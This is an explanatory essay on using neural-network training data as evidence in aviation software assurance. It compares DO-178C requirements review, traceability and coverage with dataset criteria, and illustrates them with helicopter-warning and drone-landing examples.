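# Training data as evidence in the assurance of neural networks

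## What does assurance ask of ordinary software?

Software assurance is planned work that produces evidence to justify confidence that a program meets its requirements. Regulators require it where a software fault could kill someone, as in an aircraft or a medical device. Civil aviation has one of the most mature versions, which developed around handwritten programs. Engineers now also want to use neural networks on aircraft, for example to spot debris on a runway or guide a landing by camera. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers and regulators have begun to ask whether they can review the examples as they would review requirements. To judge that idea, we need to know what reviewing requirements achieves for ordinary software.

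### Evidence and levels

Most airborne software gains approval through DO-178C, a guidance document that the US standards body RTCA wrote jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It dates from 2011, and RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* page still lists it as the current version. It consists largely of objectives, such as having verifiable requirements, and a developer must produce recorded results for each one that applies. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, though not the only possible one. A developer who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

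DO-178C gives few reasons why meeting its objectives should make anyone confident. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They use "evidence" to mean a known fact that supports a conclusion and needs no further argument, such as a test result or a mathematical theorem. An argument adds the reason why those facts are enough to support the conclusion.

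An engineer can skip most of this for a simple device and test everything, but that isn't possible for a complex system. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) notes that it may be impossible to determine all the states such a system can enter, or that there may be too many tests to run. In an exercise from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), testing all 2³⁶ combinations of inputs to a single logical expression with 36 true-or-false inputs takes almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. A survey of real avionics code from five airborne units found two expressions with 36 or more conditions.

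Engineers also cannot rely on failure rates to assure software. The FAA's guideline for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Engineers can estimate such figures for physical parts, but Hayhurst and colleagues note that the usual statistical methods do not apply to software. Developers must instead show that they worked carefully, and they must show more evidence of this when the possible failure is worse. The assurance level sets how much evidence they need. In aviation, the levels run from A to E and follow the FAA's categories of failure.

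| Level | Failure category | What the failure could cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant rise in crew workload, possibly with injuries |
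| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most |

A separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system sets the software's level before DO-178C is applied. DO-178C then sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E.

### From a sentence to a line of code

A helicopter might have a forward-looking distance sensor and a warning lamp that should light when an obstacle is nearer than 100 metres. If the safety assessors conclude that a missing warning would significantly reduce the safety margin, the failure is major and the software belongs at level C. The developers then work downwards in steps.

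| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The helicopter shall warn the pilot when an obstacle is nearer than 100 metres. |
| High-level requirement | The software shall switch the warning on within 0.2 seconds when the measured distance falls below 100 metres. |
| Low-level requirement | Every 50 milliseconds, read the distance in centimetres and the sensor's validity flag. Set the warning to true if the flag is true and the distance is below 10,000. Otherwise set it to false. |
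| Code | `warn := false; if valid and distance < 10000 then warn := true; end if;` |
| Test | With a valid reading of 9,999, expect the warning on. With a valid reading of 10,000, expect it off. |

A high-level requirement specifies what the software must do. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it with no further design work. The standard's definition of a low-level requirement, as given in Lempia and Miller's *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (2009), includes the phrase "without further information".

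The validity flag does not come from the system requirement. The designer added it because sensors sometimes return nonsense. Engineers call this a derived requirement, and under DO-178C the developers must pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Those people would probably want a second lamp, because a dark lamp now means either a clear path or a broken sensor, and the pilot cannot tell which.

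Developers also record links, in both directions, between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers call this traceability. A reviewer can follow the links from the 100-metre requirement to confirm that somebody implemented and tested it. The reviewer can also trace any line of code back to the reason for it, and notice lines that have none. If the operator later decides that 150 metres would be better, developers can follow the links to the constant 10,000 and to the tests on either side of it.

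### What a reviewer checks

Before anyone builds on the high-level requirement, a reviewer has to check that it complies with the system requirement above it. Suppose the sensor sits four metres behind the tip of the rotor. An obstacle 100 metres from the sensor is then only 96 metres from the blades, so the high-level requirement does not satisfy the system requirement. The reviewer also checks for conflicts with other requirements, one of which might switch off all warning lamps during the last 50 metres of a landing, and confirms the trace to the system requirement.

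From level C upwards, the requirement must also be verifiable, meaning that a test or analysis could show whether the software meets it. For example, "within 0.2 seconds" is verifiable, but "promptly" is not. At level B, some checks, including the one for compliance, must be independent, which means that the person who checks a requirement cannot be the one who wrote it.

Accuracy is on the list from level D, but it is the only item on it that DO-178C does not define. To complete their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon had to assume that the developer and regulator share a definition from elsewhere. For the helicopter, a reviewer might check only the figures and the units.

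Their reconstruction also revealed other weaknesses. They found no objective that directly obliges a developer to show that the requirements are complete, and they found that the step from correct software to safe software depends entirely on the separate safety assessment. If 100 metres is too short a distance for a helicopter at speed, every requirement can pass review and every test can succeed, but the pilot can still hit the wire. For many objectives, they could find no stated reason. The committee that revised the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but agreed much less on why.

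How well the whole procedure works is therefore harder to establish than its long use might suggest. The same two researchers, Graydon and Holloway, grant in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, yet conclude that little is known about whether the standards "work". Extending the procedure to training data means extending something that rests more on experience and professional agreement than on measurement.

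### Coverage

Testers write tests from the requirements, using both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as an invalid reading. They then measure how thorough the tests are in two ways, and the order matters. First they measure requirements coverage, which shows whether each requirement has tests and whether those tests include both normal and abnormal cases. Then they measure code coverage, which shows how much of the program those tests ran.

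Hayhurst and colleagues explain that writing tests from the code defeats the purpose of testing, even though it can reach full code coverage faster. A tester who works this way tends to take the program's own output as the right answer, and will never notice a function that the programmer forgot to write.

There are stricter and looser ways to measure code coverage, and the helicopter's two-condition check is enough to tell them apart:

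- Statement coverage, which DO-178C requires from level C, means that the tests have run every statement. One test does it here: a valid reading of 50 metres. But if the programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", that test would still pass.
- Decision coverage, from level B, means that every decision has come out both true and false. Adding a valid reading of 150 metres achieves this and exposes the mistaken "or". A programmer who had left out the validity flag altogether would still get away with it.
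- Modified condition/decision coverage, required at level A, means that the tests have shown each condition changing the outcome by itself. That takes a third test, an invalid reading of 50 metres, which must leave the lamp dark. The missing flag now comes to light.

In general, the strictest of these measures needs at least one more test than there are inputs. The expression with 36 inputs therefore needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination of inputs would take roughly 69 billion.

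The most informative part of a coverage report is often the code that no test has run. Suppose the programmer left in a branch from bench trials that turns the warning off below five metres. No requirement mentions five metres, so no tester has tried a shorter distance, and the coverage report lists the branch as unexecuted. An engineer must then find out why. The testers may have missed a case, or the requirements may omit something the program needs. In this example the branch is an unintended function, and the engineer should delete it. Writing a test just to run the branch would raise the coverage percentage and hide the fault.

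### A component that learns from examples

If a camera replaces the distance sensor, the low-level requirement can no longer be written, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a power line 90 metres away. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* gives the example of a developer who has many gigabytes of bird photographs but still has no specification of a hummingbird.

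What developers can do is collect images and attach the right answer to each, here "obstacle within 100 metres" or "no obstacle". The answer is the image's label. Supervised training uses these pairs to set the network's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, layer after layer, on the way to an output. The weights begin at some starting values. The training algorithm runs a batch of images through the network and computes a single number, the loss L, for how far the outputs lie from the labels. It then moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

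w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The last term is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training. The algorithm repeats the step, often many thousands of times, until the loss stops falling by a useful amount. The developers then freeze the weights. The result is a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data.

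A low loss on the training images proves little, since a large network can more or less memorise them. The network has to answer correctly for images it has never met. Developers therefore divide their examples before they start. The algorithm sets the weights on the training set. The developers compare rival versions of the network on a validation set and keep the best. They picked the winner for its score on those images, so the score flatters it, and they need a test set that has played no part in any choice to get a fair final figure. The training and validation sets together are the development data. The test set is the qualification data. (Aviation engineers use "validation" differently, for checking that requirements are complete and correct, and the two senses are easy to mix up.)

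Even a fair figure holds only for conditions like those in the test images. Developers therefore define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the helicopter, it might be daylight, visibility above two kilometres and speeds below 60 knots. The FAA similarly expects ordinary equipment to function throughout the aircraft's normal operating envelope and in the weather the aircraft would reasonably be expected to meet. But while snow on the ground does not affect the comparison `distance < 10000`, provided the sensor still measures correctly, it changes nearly every pixel in the camera image, and a network trained only on summer images may then behave unpredictably.

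The helicopter's system requirement still applies after the change to a camera, and so does the high-level requirement, with some rewording. The links below them in the chain are lost. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to trace the weights' values to the functions the network performs. A reviewer who picks one weight among millions cannot find the requirement it serves or tell whether a slightly different value would have been a mistake.

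A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, because the network's behaviour comes from its weights. The program that runs the network is mostly a short routine of multiplications and additions, and it executes in much the same way whatever the camera records. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but Goodloe finds that measure easy to satisfy and not very meaningful.

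The hand-written program contains the number 10,000 because an engineer read "100 metres" in a requirement and converted it to centimetres. An algorithm computed the network's weights from the training images rather than from a requirement, so some engineers have proposed reviewing the images as if they were the missing requirements.

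## How can a dataset take the place of requirements?

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) hold that training data captures the requirements that the trained network should satisfy. Anyone who argues that the network behaves correctly must therefore explain how the data captures those requirements.

### The argument

Their reasoning runs in five steps.

1. Developers of ordinary safety-related software refine each requirement until a programmer can turn it into code without ambiguity.
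2. Nobody refines the requirements of a neural network that far. Developers can write detailed requirements for the training algorithm, which is an ordinary program, but they can describe the trained network's behaviour only in general terms. If they could describe it exactly, Banks and Ashmore add, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related task.
3. The behaviour still has a source. The training data dictates it, in combination with the learning algorithm and the network's structure.
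4. In ordinary software, the low-level requirements dictate the behaviour. Engineers can therefore consider the training data "an abstract form" of the low-level requirements.
5. Confidence in the network then depends on confidence in the data, and reviewers can start from the criteria by which they already judge low-level requirements.

The argument depends most on the claim that data dictates behaviour. Two years earlier, Lennon and Ashmore (2017), in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, had pointed out that developers could train the same generic network software for two very different functions. Suppose a team uses the program that trained the helicopter's obstacle network to train a new network on runway photographs labelled "debris" or "clear". The result is a debris detector. The code is unchanged, so a reviewer who wants to know why the two networks differ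 has to look at the images and labels.

Aircraft already carry a lot of data that nobody treats as requirements, such as navigation databases. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, engineers from aerospace, railway and automotive companies, explain in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) that training data is different because a neural network's logic comes from it. A navigation database can strongly affect what a system does, but the code still describes everything the system could do, and an engineer can verify some of the system's properties without looking at the data.

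Banks and Ashmore turned to the data because they could not see how to maintain the usual chain of requirements. They started from the five "4+1" principles, which Hawkins and colleagues distilled from software safety standards in 2013. The first four are that developers should identify the system's safety requirements, preserve their intent while breaking them down, satisfy them in the finished software, and deal with any hazards that the software itself introduces. The "+1" is that confidence in the other four should match the risk. Banks and Ashmore judged that, with the methods of 2019, developers of neural networks could adequately follow only the first principle and the "+1". A separate monitor might contain the network's mistakes, but it could also cancel the benefit of using a network. In *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, Ashmore and Sharp (2022) set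 the principles aside for new kinds of computing technology because they believe many people associate the principles too closely with the step-by-step breakdown of requirements.

It is hard to preserve the intent of a requirement while making it precise. In the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019), Ashmore takes the rule that an aircraft's thrust reversers should be available only while it is on the ground. An engineer might define "on the ground" as a signal from the weight switches on both main undercarriage legs. A damaged switch would then block the reversers, so the engineer also accepts one switch together with a spinning wheel. But an aircraft landing in a crosswind can rest on one leg, and on a wet runway that leg's wheel may slide without turning, so the definition still fails. The author of the original rule meant it to cover all these cases, though it mentions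 none of them. For a learned component, Ashmore suggests listing such cases and asking how the training data represents each one and how the tests address it.

### Seven criteria and nine areas

Banks and Ashmore took seven review criteria for low-level requirements from DO-178C and numbered them R1 to R7. The criteria can be illustrated with the helicopter's low-level requirement, which is to read the distance every 50 milliseconds and compare it with 10,000 centimetres.

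| | The low-level requirement is... | A reviewer of the helicopter's requirement might ask |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | compliant with the high-level requirements | Does the lamp come on within 0.2 seconds, as the requirement above demands? |
| R2 | accurate and consistent | Is the distance in centimetres throughout? |
| R3 | compatible with the target computer | Can the computer on board read the sensor every 50 milliseconds? |
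| R4 | verifiable | Can a tester show that the software obeys it? |
| R5 | in line with standards | Does it follow the project's rules for writing requirements? |
| R6 | traceable | Which high-level requirement does it serve? |
| R7 | algorithmically correct | Does the logic give the right answer for every combination of distance and validity flag? |

Some of these questions are hard to apply to a photograph or a row of sensor readings. Banks and Ashmore therefore translated the criteria into nine areas where reviewers need confidence in the data, D1 to D9, and linked each area to the relevant criteria. The explanations in the middle column are simplified.

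| | The data... | In practice, for example | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | Each example illustrates a case that the requirement should cover | R6, R7 |
| D2 | does not contain bias | The choice of examples does not skew what the network learns | R7 |
| D3 | is sufficient | The examples are numerous and varied enough | R1 |
| D4 | is syntactically and semantically correct | Values have the right format and agree with the real world | R2, R7 |
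| D5 | addresses normal and robustness behaviours | Some examples contain faults | R1 |
| D6 | is self-consistent | Matching inputs do not have contradictory labels | R2 |
| D7 | conforms to standards | The files follow the project's rules for data | R5 |
| D8 | is compatible with the target computer | The examples have the form that the computer on board will receive | R3 |
| D9 | is verifiable | Someone can check the data | R4 |

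Banks and Ashmore link R1, compliance with the high-level requirements, to sufficiency and robustness, although D1, the link to those requirements' intent, might seem a more natural match. They do not explain the choice, but it makes sense if compliance is a property of the whole dataset. A single recording of a landing can be relevant to a requirement about landings, but only a large and varied collection could satisfy it.

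Banks and Ashmore observe that each of the seven criteria is covered by at least one area. They take this as a sign that the nine areas are necessary, though they say the areas may not be sufficient. The table shows that no criterion was left out, but an area is necessary only if removing it would leave a criterion uncovered. That is true only of D1, D7, D8 and D9. If a developer dropped the check for bias (D2), D1 and D4 would still cover R7. There are good reasons to check for bias, but they come from experience with machine learning, not from the table. Banks and Ashmore also name several concerns outside the nine areas, including where the data came from, who controls it and how much processing it needed.

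Ashmore later worked on a shorter list. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, repeat that data "encode the requirements" and ask for four properties:

- **Relevant:** a collection of German road signs would not do for a car in the UK.
- **Complete:** the examples contain suitable combinations of features across the conditions of use. A set of animal photographs fails if each species always appears against the same background.
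- **Balanced:** no class of example is so rare within the dataset that the network learns it badly.
- **Accurate:** sensor errors and wrong labels have not distorted the examples.

Separating "complete" from "balanced" is an improvement. Banks and Ashmore discuss much the same problem, a shortage of examples from some environments, under both D2 and D3, so a reviewer could struggle to decide which heading a gap belongs under.

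### A drone that has to notice its own landing

Banks and Ashmore illustrate the nine areas with a fictional medium-sized drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. The usual undercarriage switch would not work on such ground, so the designers choose a neural network with four inputs: vertical and horizontal acceleration from an inertial navigation system, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed from an air data computer. The network must classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed.

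All of that fits into a high-level requirement. An ordinary project would have low-level requirements below it with thresholds, such as how large a jolt counts as a touchdown. Here the examples have to establish the difference between the classes.

The developers record a light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in various weather. They cannot afford many landings, and few pilots would land with a sensor deliberately disabled, so they use a tool to generate a larger, synthetic dataset from the recordings and train the network on it. A reviewer can easily see what a recorded landing illustrates (D1), apart from the odd outlier, but needs detailed knowledge of both the drone and the tool to judge a synthetic one.

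The tool can also amplify any bias in the recordings (D2). If the weather was nearly always dry, the synthetic landings may be nearly all dry too, and the larger number of examples will make the dataset look better than it is. Where examples remain sparse (D3), the operator may have to restrict the drone's use until someone collects more. Such a gap resembles a missing requirement in ordinary software. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics manufacturer, lists "missing requirements / insufficient data" as a single item among the faults that code coverage cannot detect.

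Some aspects of correctness (D4) are easy to check. For example, a simple script can find an airspeed that is out of range. It is much harder to establish that the synthetic data follows the same distributions as the real world, or that no attacker has altered a small fraction of the data (data poisoning).

A few rows of data make the last two areas easier to follow. The figures here are only illustrative.

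| Situation | Vertical acceleration | Horizontal acceleration | Height | Airspeed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, level flight | 0.1 g | 0.1 g | 100 ft | 50 knots | In the air |
| Firm landing | 1.0 g | 0.4 g | 0 ft | 50 knots | Landing |
| Firm landing with a faulty altimeter | 1.0 g | 0.4 g | 100 ft | 50 knots | Landing |
| Very smooth landing on wet ground | 0.1 g | 0.1 g | 100 ft | 50 knots | Landing |

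The row with the faulty altimeter is a robustness example (D5). Given enough rows like it, the network can learn to discount the height when the other inputs indicate a landing. Banks and Ashmore think it is reasonable to prepare the drone for the failure of any one input, but not for the failure of three at once. They do not discuss the failure of two. Both accelerations come from the inertial navigation system, so one broken device could remove half the inputs. Somebody has to decide whether to include that case in the dataset, just as they would have to decide whether to write a requirement for it.

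The smooth landing on wet ground causes a conflict between labels (D6). The drone touches down so gently that the accelerations stay low, and stray reflections from the wet surface make the altimeter read high. So the four inputs match those of level flight, although the label is "landing". Both labels are correct, but the network can give only one answer for the same input.

Training resolves the conflict in a way that no engineer specified. Suppose nine in ten of the rows with these readings come from level flight and one in ten from smooth landings. If q is the probability that the network gives to "in the air", a loss function in common use for classification, cross-entropy, has this average value over those rows:

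L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, so the network will tend to report that the drone is in the air and miss the smooth landings. If the synthetic data contained mostly smooth landings instead, the network would tend to report a landing during level flight. These errors could have very different consequences, and the proportion of each kind of row in the dataset determines which one occurs.

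Banks and Ashmore suggest using statistics to look for examples that share a label but have inputs that follow different distributions. The smooth landings would stand out. More data of the same kind would not help, so the designers may have to add another sensor that can separate the two cases. A reviewer who finds two conflicting sentences in ordinary requirements also has to send the conflict back to the designers.

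Banks and Ashmore regard D7 to D9 as unchanged from ordinary software, although they concede that direct verification may be impossible for a network that learns general behaviour. They trained no network and collected no data for the drone example. The example shows that reviewers can ask sensible questions about a dataset, but it does not measure how much safer the answers would make the drone.

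### Four places in the chain

Engineers who connect data with requirements can mean at least four different things, and each one gives the reviewer something different to read. The drone's requirements could be arranged in any of these ways:

| Placement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | What a reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as low-level requirements | The sentence about four inputs and four classes | The examples | The examples, to compare them with that sentence |
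| Data as high-level requirements | The examples | The trained network, or another form of design | The examples, to compare them with the system requirement to detect a landing |
| Trained network as low-level requirements | The sentence about four inputs and four classes | The network's structure and weights | The weights, or test results in their place |
| Written requirements about the data | Sentences, including some about what the dataset must contain | Depends on the project | Those sentences, and then the dataset to see whether it obeys them |

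Banks and Ashmore treat data as low-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) treats datasets as high-level requirements because they directly define the system's behaviour, which is almost the same reason Banks and Ashmore give. The choice between the two affects the assurance levels at which DO-178C requires a review.

Picard and colleagues also lean towards the higher position. They describe the dataset as, to some extent, an "explicit, or enumerated, version" of the high-level specification. Their example is a system that recognises railway signals. A written specification might require it to report the state of the signal ahead, while a dataset lists thousands of images with the right answer for each. They conclude that someone must validate every pair of input and answer against the specification before training. But elsewhere in the paper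 they compare the role of data to that of binary code, which is at the bottom of the chain. The comparison makes sense if they mean only that data determines behaviour, but then it doesn't show where a reviewer should place the data.

In their earlier work on low-criticality systems, Dmitriev and colleagues used the trained network as the low-level requirements. They proposed that developers train the network before the software project begins and hand it over as a finished design. The idea comes from model-based development, in which engineers design a function as a model, and programmers or tools turn it into code. A frozen network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can implement it directly, perhaps with some extra text about the matrix multiplication library. Under DO-178C, a programmer should need no information beyond the low-level requirements. A frozen network meets that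 criterion better than a dataset does, because nobody can code the drone's classifier from recordings of landings until training has produced the weights.

Written requirements about the data are the most conventional of the four. A reviewer can judge "the dataset shall contain at least 200 landings on wet grass" by ordinary criteria such as verifiability, which "the dataset shall contain enough landings" would fail. Requirements can then govern the dataset without the dataset being a requirement itself. Picard and colleagues collect such sentences in a dataset requirement specification. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation standard for machine learning, likewise describes system-level requirements that guide the quality of the data.

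An engineer can combine these positions. In the runway sign project, Dmitriev and colleagues treated the datasets as high-level requirements and the trained networks as low-level requirements, and also wrote requirements for the datasets' contents. If two people report that they "reviewed the requirements" of such a system, one may have examined the datasets and the other the written requirements for them.

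Regulators have not settled on one position either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), writing from inside the aircraft industry, say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training rather than from written "shall" requirements. By their account, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to write requirements for the quality of their data. The FAA has told industry that data must cover the whole domain of valid inputs "to define the intended behavior". That wording comes close to treating the data as a requirement.

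The idea has spread beyond aviation. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, the safety consultancy Adelard concludes that training data "provides the specification of the AI system". The designers' written requirements still exist, so the system has two specifications, and Adelard thinks the two are likely to be inconsistent. If the drone's designers counted a touchdown as a landing only when the drone stayed on the ground, but the people who labelled the recordings also counted a bounce, the network would learn the labellers' definition.

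## Where does the comparison with software requirements fail?

Banks and Ashmore called training data "an abstract form" of low-level requirements, but there are large differences between the two, and six of them matter for assurance. Engineers can make up for some of these by giving the reviewer other material to examine along with the data, but others remain however carefully the reviewer works.

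### An example covers only one case

The helicopter's requirement applies to every distance: below 100 metres, the warning comes on. Suppose a developer replaces it with four examples.

| Distance | Label |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | Warn |
| 80 metres | Warn |
| 120 metres | Do not warn |
| 200 metres | Do not warn |

A component that warns below 85 metres gets all four examples right, and so does one that warns below 115 metres. Only the second warns of obstacles between those distances, so the first gives no warning of a wire at 90 metres. A reviewer who checks the examples will not find this fault, because all four are correct.

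More examples narrow the gap. With one example for every metre from 0 to 200, 201 in all, the threshold is uncertain by only a metre. But the landing drone has four inputs, and covering every combination at 201 values each would take about 1.6 billion examples. A colour image of 900 by 256 pixels has 691,200 inputs, so covering every combination would take far more.

For small systems, dense data can still solve this problem. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists extremely dense training and test sets as one way to justify the claim that a network has no unintended behaviour, provided the network has only a few numerical inputs with known limits. He also suggests rounding each input to a value in the training set. In the example above, a reading of 95 metres would become 80, and the component could only give the answers in the table, so the data would specify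 its behaviour completely. Cofer does not extend this to images.

For images, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, propose an extra document between the requirement and the data. Their example requirement, to recognise obstacles in urban surroundings, applies equally to every image in an urban dataset, so linking the images to it doesn't justify any particular image. Their "domain coverage model" divides the surroundings into kinds, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and developers link each image to one of these. The division is too coarse if too many images fall under one kind and too fine if too few do, but Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few".

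The safety conference SAFECOMP 2019 rejected the paper, and the two researchers published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirement. The objection is fair, because engineers can use the model to discover that a dataset contains no roundabouts, but not to determine what a network will do at a roundabout that differs from the ones in the images.

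### The same examples can produce different networks

A programmer should be able to write code from low-level requirements without further information, but a training algorithm needs a good deal of information beyond the training data, and that information affects the result.

An algorithm could use the same four distances to set the warning threshold, moving it in steps of 20 metres until all four examples are classified correctly. The threshold stops at 85 metres if it starts at 5, and at 115 metres if it starts at 295. The starting value, which is not in the data, therefore determines whether the helicopter warns too late or too early.

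Real training involves many such choices. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes a usual sequence that includes choosing the network's structure, the loss function and the method for adjusting the weights. Developers may afterwards remove connections or store the weights with fewer bits to fit the network on a small computer, which can also change its performance. Many teams also use augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored or darkened images.

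Aravantinos and Diehl therefore replace the low-level requirements with the training data together with the network's structure and a "learning configuration", which includes the loss function, the learning rate, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware. A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Together, the data, structure and configuration should be just enough to determine one trained network.

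In 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested how much the seed matters in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs from the ImageNet collection, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They repeated the test with 30 larger networks that shared the same preliminary training on a much bigger collection. These did far better on the pixelated photographs, at 55.5%, but their results still varied several times more than on ordinary ones. In a medical test, networks for detecting eye disease that differed only in their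 seeds diverged most on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other inputs. For example, a dataset of clear photographs does not specify what a network should do with pixelated ones, so something other than the data determines how the network handles them.

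In a later paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2024), Jordan examined repeated training runs on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Test scores differed between runs mostly because each run happened to get different images right in a limited test set. Accuracy over the whole population of similar images hardly varied. So if the data covers the operational design domain well, the seed should have little effect on the average error rate. It can still affect which wires the helicopter fails to detect, and it can have a large effect where there is little data.

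Developers can and should record the whole learning configuration so that others can repeat the training. But a reviewer who reads "seed 17" can only confirm that the developers used that seed. The reviewer can't tell from it why the resulting network handles a blurred image better than the one trained with seed 18.

### A network can miss examples, or memorise them

With ordinary code, one wrong result is a bug. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a lecture from Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, gives the example of a function that calculates tax deductions. Nobody would call the function correct if it worked for only 98% of customers. For a network that detects cancer in scans, however, 95% accuracy may be quite good. Aravantinos and Diehl likewise do not expect a network to pass all its tests. If the examples are requirements, developers routinely accept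 a product that violates some of them.

A network can also satisfy every training example and still be useless. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in 2017 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which belong to ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", with random ones, so the images gave no clue to their labels. A standard network still learned the assigned label of every training image, but it was right on about 10% of new images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same kind of network also reached 100% on the training images, and it classified up to 89% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised random labels for about 95% of more than a million images.

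A programmer could cheat in much the same way by writing a program that contains a list of the test inputs and expected answers, but a reviewer would notice the list in the code. Memorised answers in a network are spread over its weights, and only new examples can expose them.

But memorising sometimes helps. Feldman and Zhang found in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) that image classifiers became less accurate on new images when they were trained without the unusual examples they would otherwise have memorised. If the drone's dataset contains a single landing on volcanic ash, memorising that example may give the network its best chance of handling another such landing.

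Engineers can restore a strict pass-or-fail standard by writing the requirement as a rate, such as "the network shall detect at least 99% of obstacles within 100 metres". But a network can meet this requirement and still fail consistently in one kind of situation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show a power line against a low sun. A network that misses exactly those 100 scores 99%, but it would probably miss the power line on every evening flight in those conditions.

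Kaestner's *Model Quality*, a set of slides for software engineers, gives the example of a door camera that never detects anyone under five feet tall. He recommends separate test sets with separate targets. A voice assistant should understand "call mom" almost every time, and its accuracy should be similar for people with different accents. Developers may accept lower accuracy on very hard inputs. Somebody has to write down these groups and targets, so part of the specification is again written in words.

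### Training settles conflicts without asking anyone

People resolve conflicts between requirements, but a network can be trained on conflicting labels without anyone resolving them. In the drone example, the network learned whichever label was more common, however dangerous the resulting mistakes would be.

Developers can change that by attaching a cost to each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that there is an obstacle within 100 metres, given what the camera records. If a missed obstacle costs M and a false alarm costs F, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and no warning has an expected cost of pM. The warning is the cheaper choice when

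p > F / (F + M)

If a missed obstacle and a false alarm are equally bad, the warning lamp should come on only when p, the probability of an obstacle, is above one half. If a missed obstacle is 20 times worse, the lamp should come on whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. It would then come on for a blurred shape that turns out to be a wire one time in ten. Reviewers can dispute the number 20 as they could a written requirement.

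Aravantinos and Diehl suggest something similar for the measure developers use to compare versions of a network. For instance, the measure could allow mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not the reverse.

This answers the objection only in part. The same cost ratio applies to every conflict in the data, including unnoticed ones that a person might have settled differently. Some conflicts also disappear before a reviewer opens the files. If two labellers see a wire in an image, a third does not, and the project keeps the majority's answer, the dataset contains one label and no record of the disagreement. According to the Carnegie Mellon lecture, human judges often disagree, and developers may have no reliable ground truth for comparison.

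### Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement

Engineers use traceability to find code without a requirement and requirements without code. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a program could link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They consider such links "irrelevant in practice", because a reviewer who followed one would not understand either the weight or the examples. Cofer makes the related point that no layer, neuron, weight or line of code in a network represents a design choice that came from a particular requirement. Interpretability researchers have since worked out what some neurons respond to, but a reviewer would need an account of all of them.

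DO-178C's rules for files such as configuration tables don't seem to solve the problem for large networks. The rules cover files that change what a program does without changing the program itself, and a file of weights fits that description. But the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues judge practical for small, simple tables and impossible for a large network.

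Aravantinos and Diehl would trace engineers' decisions instead. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so they should link each version to the previous one and to a measurement showing that it improved. A reviewer can at least follow that history. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the final version and presenting it as a lucky first attempt.

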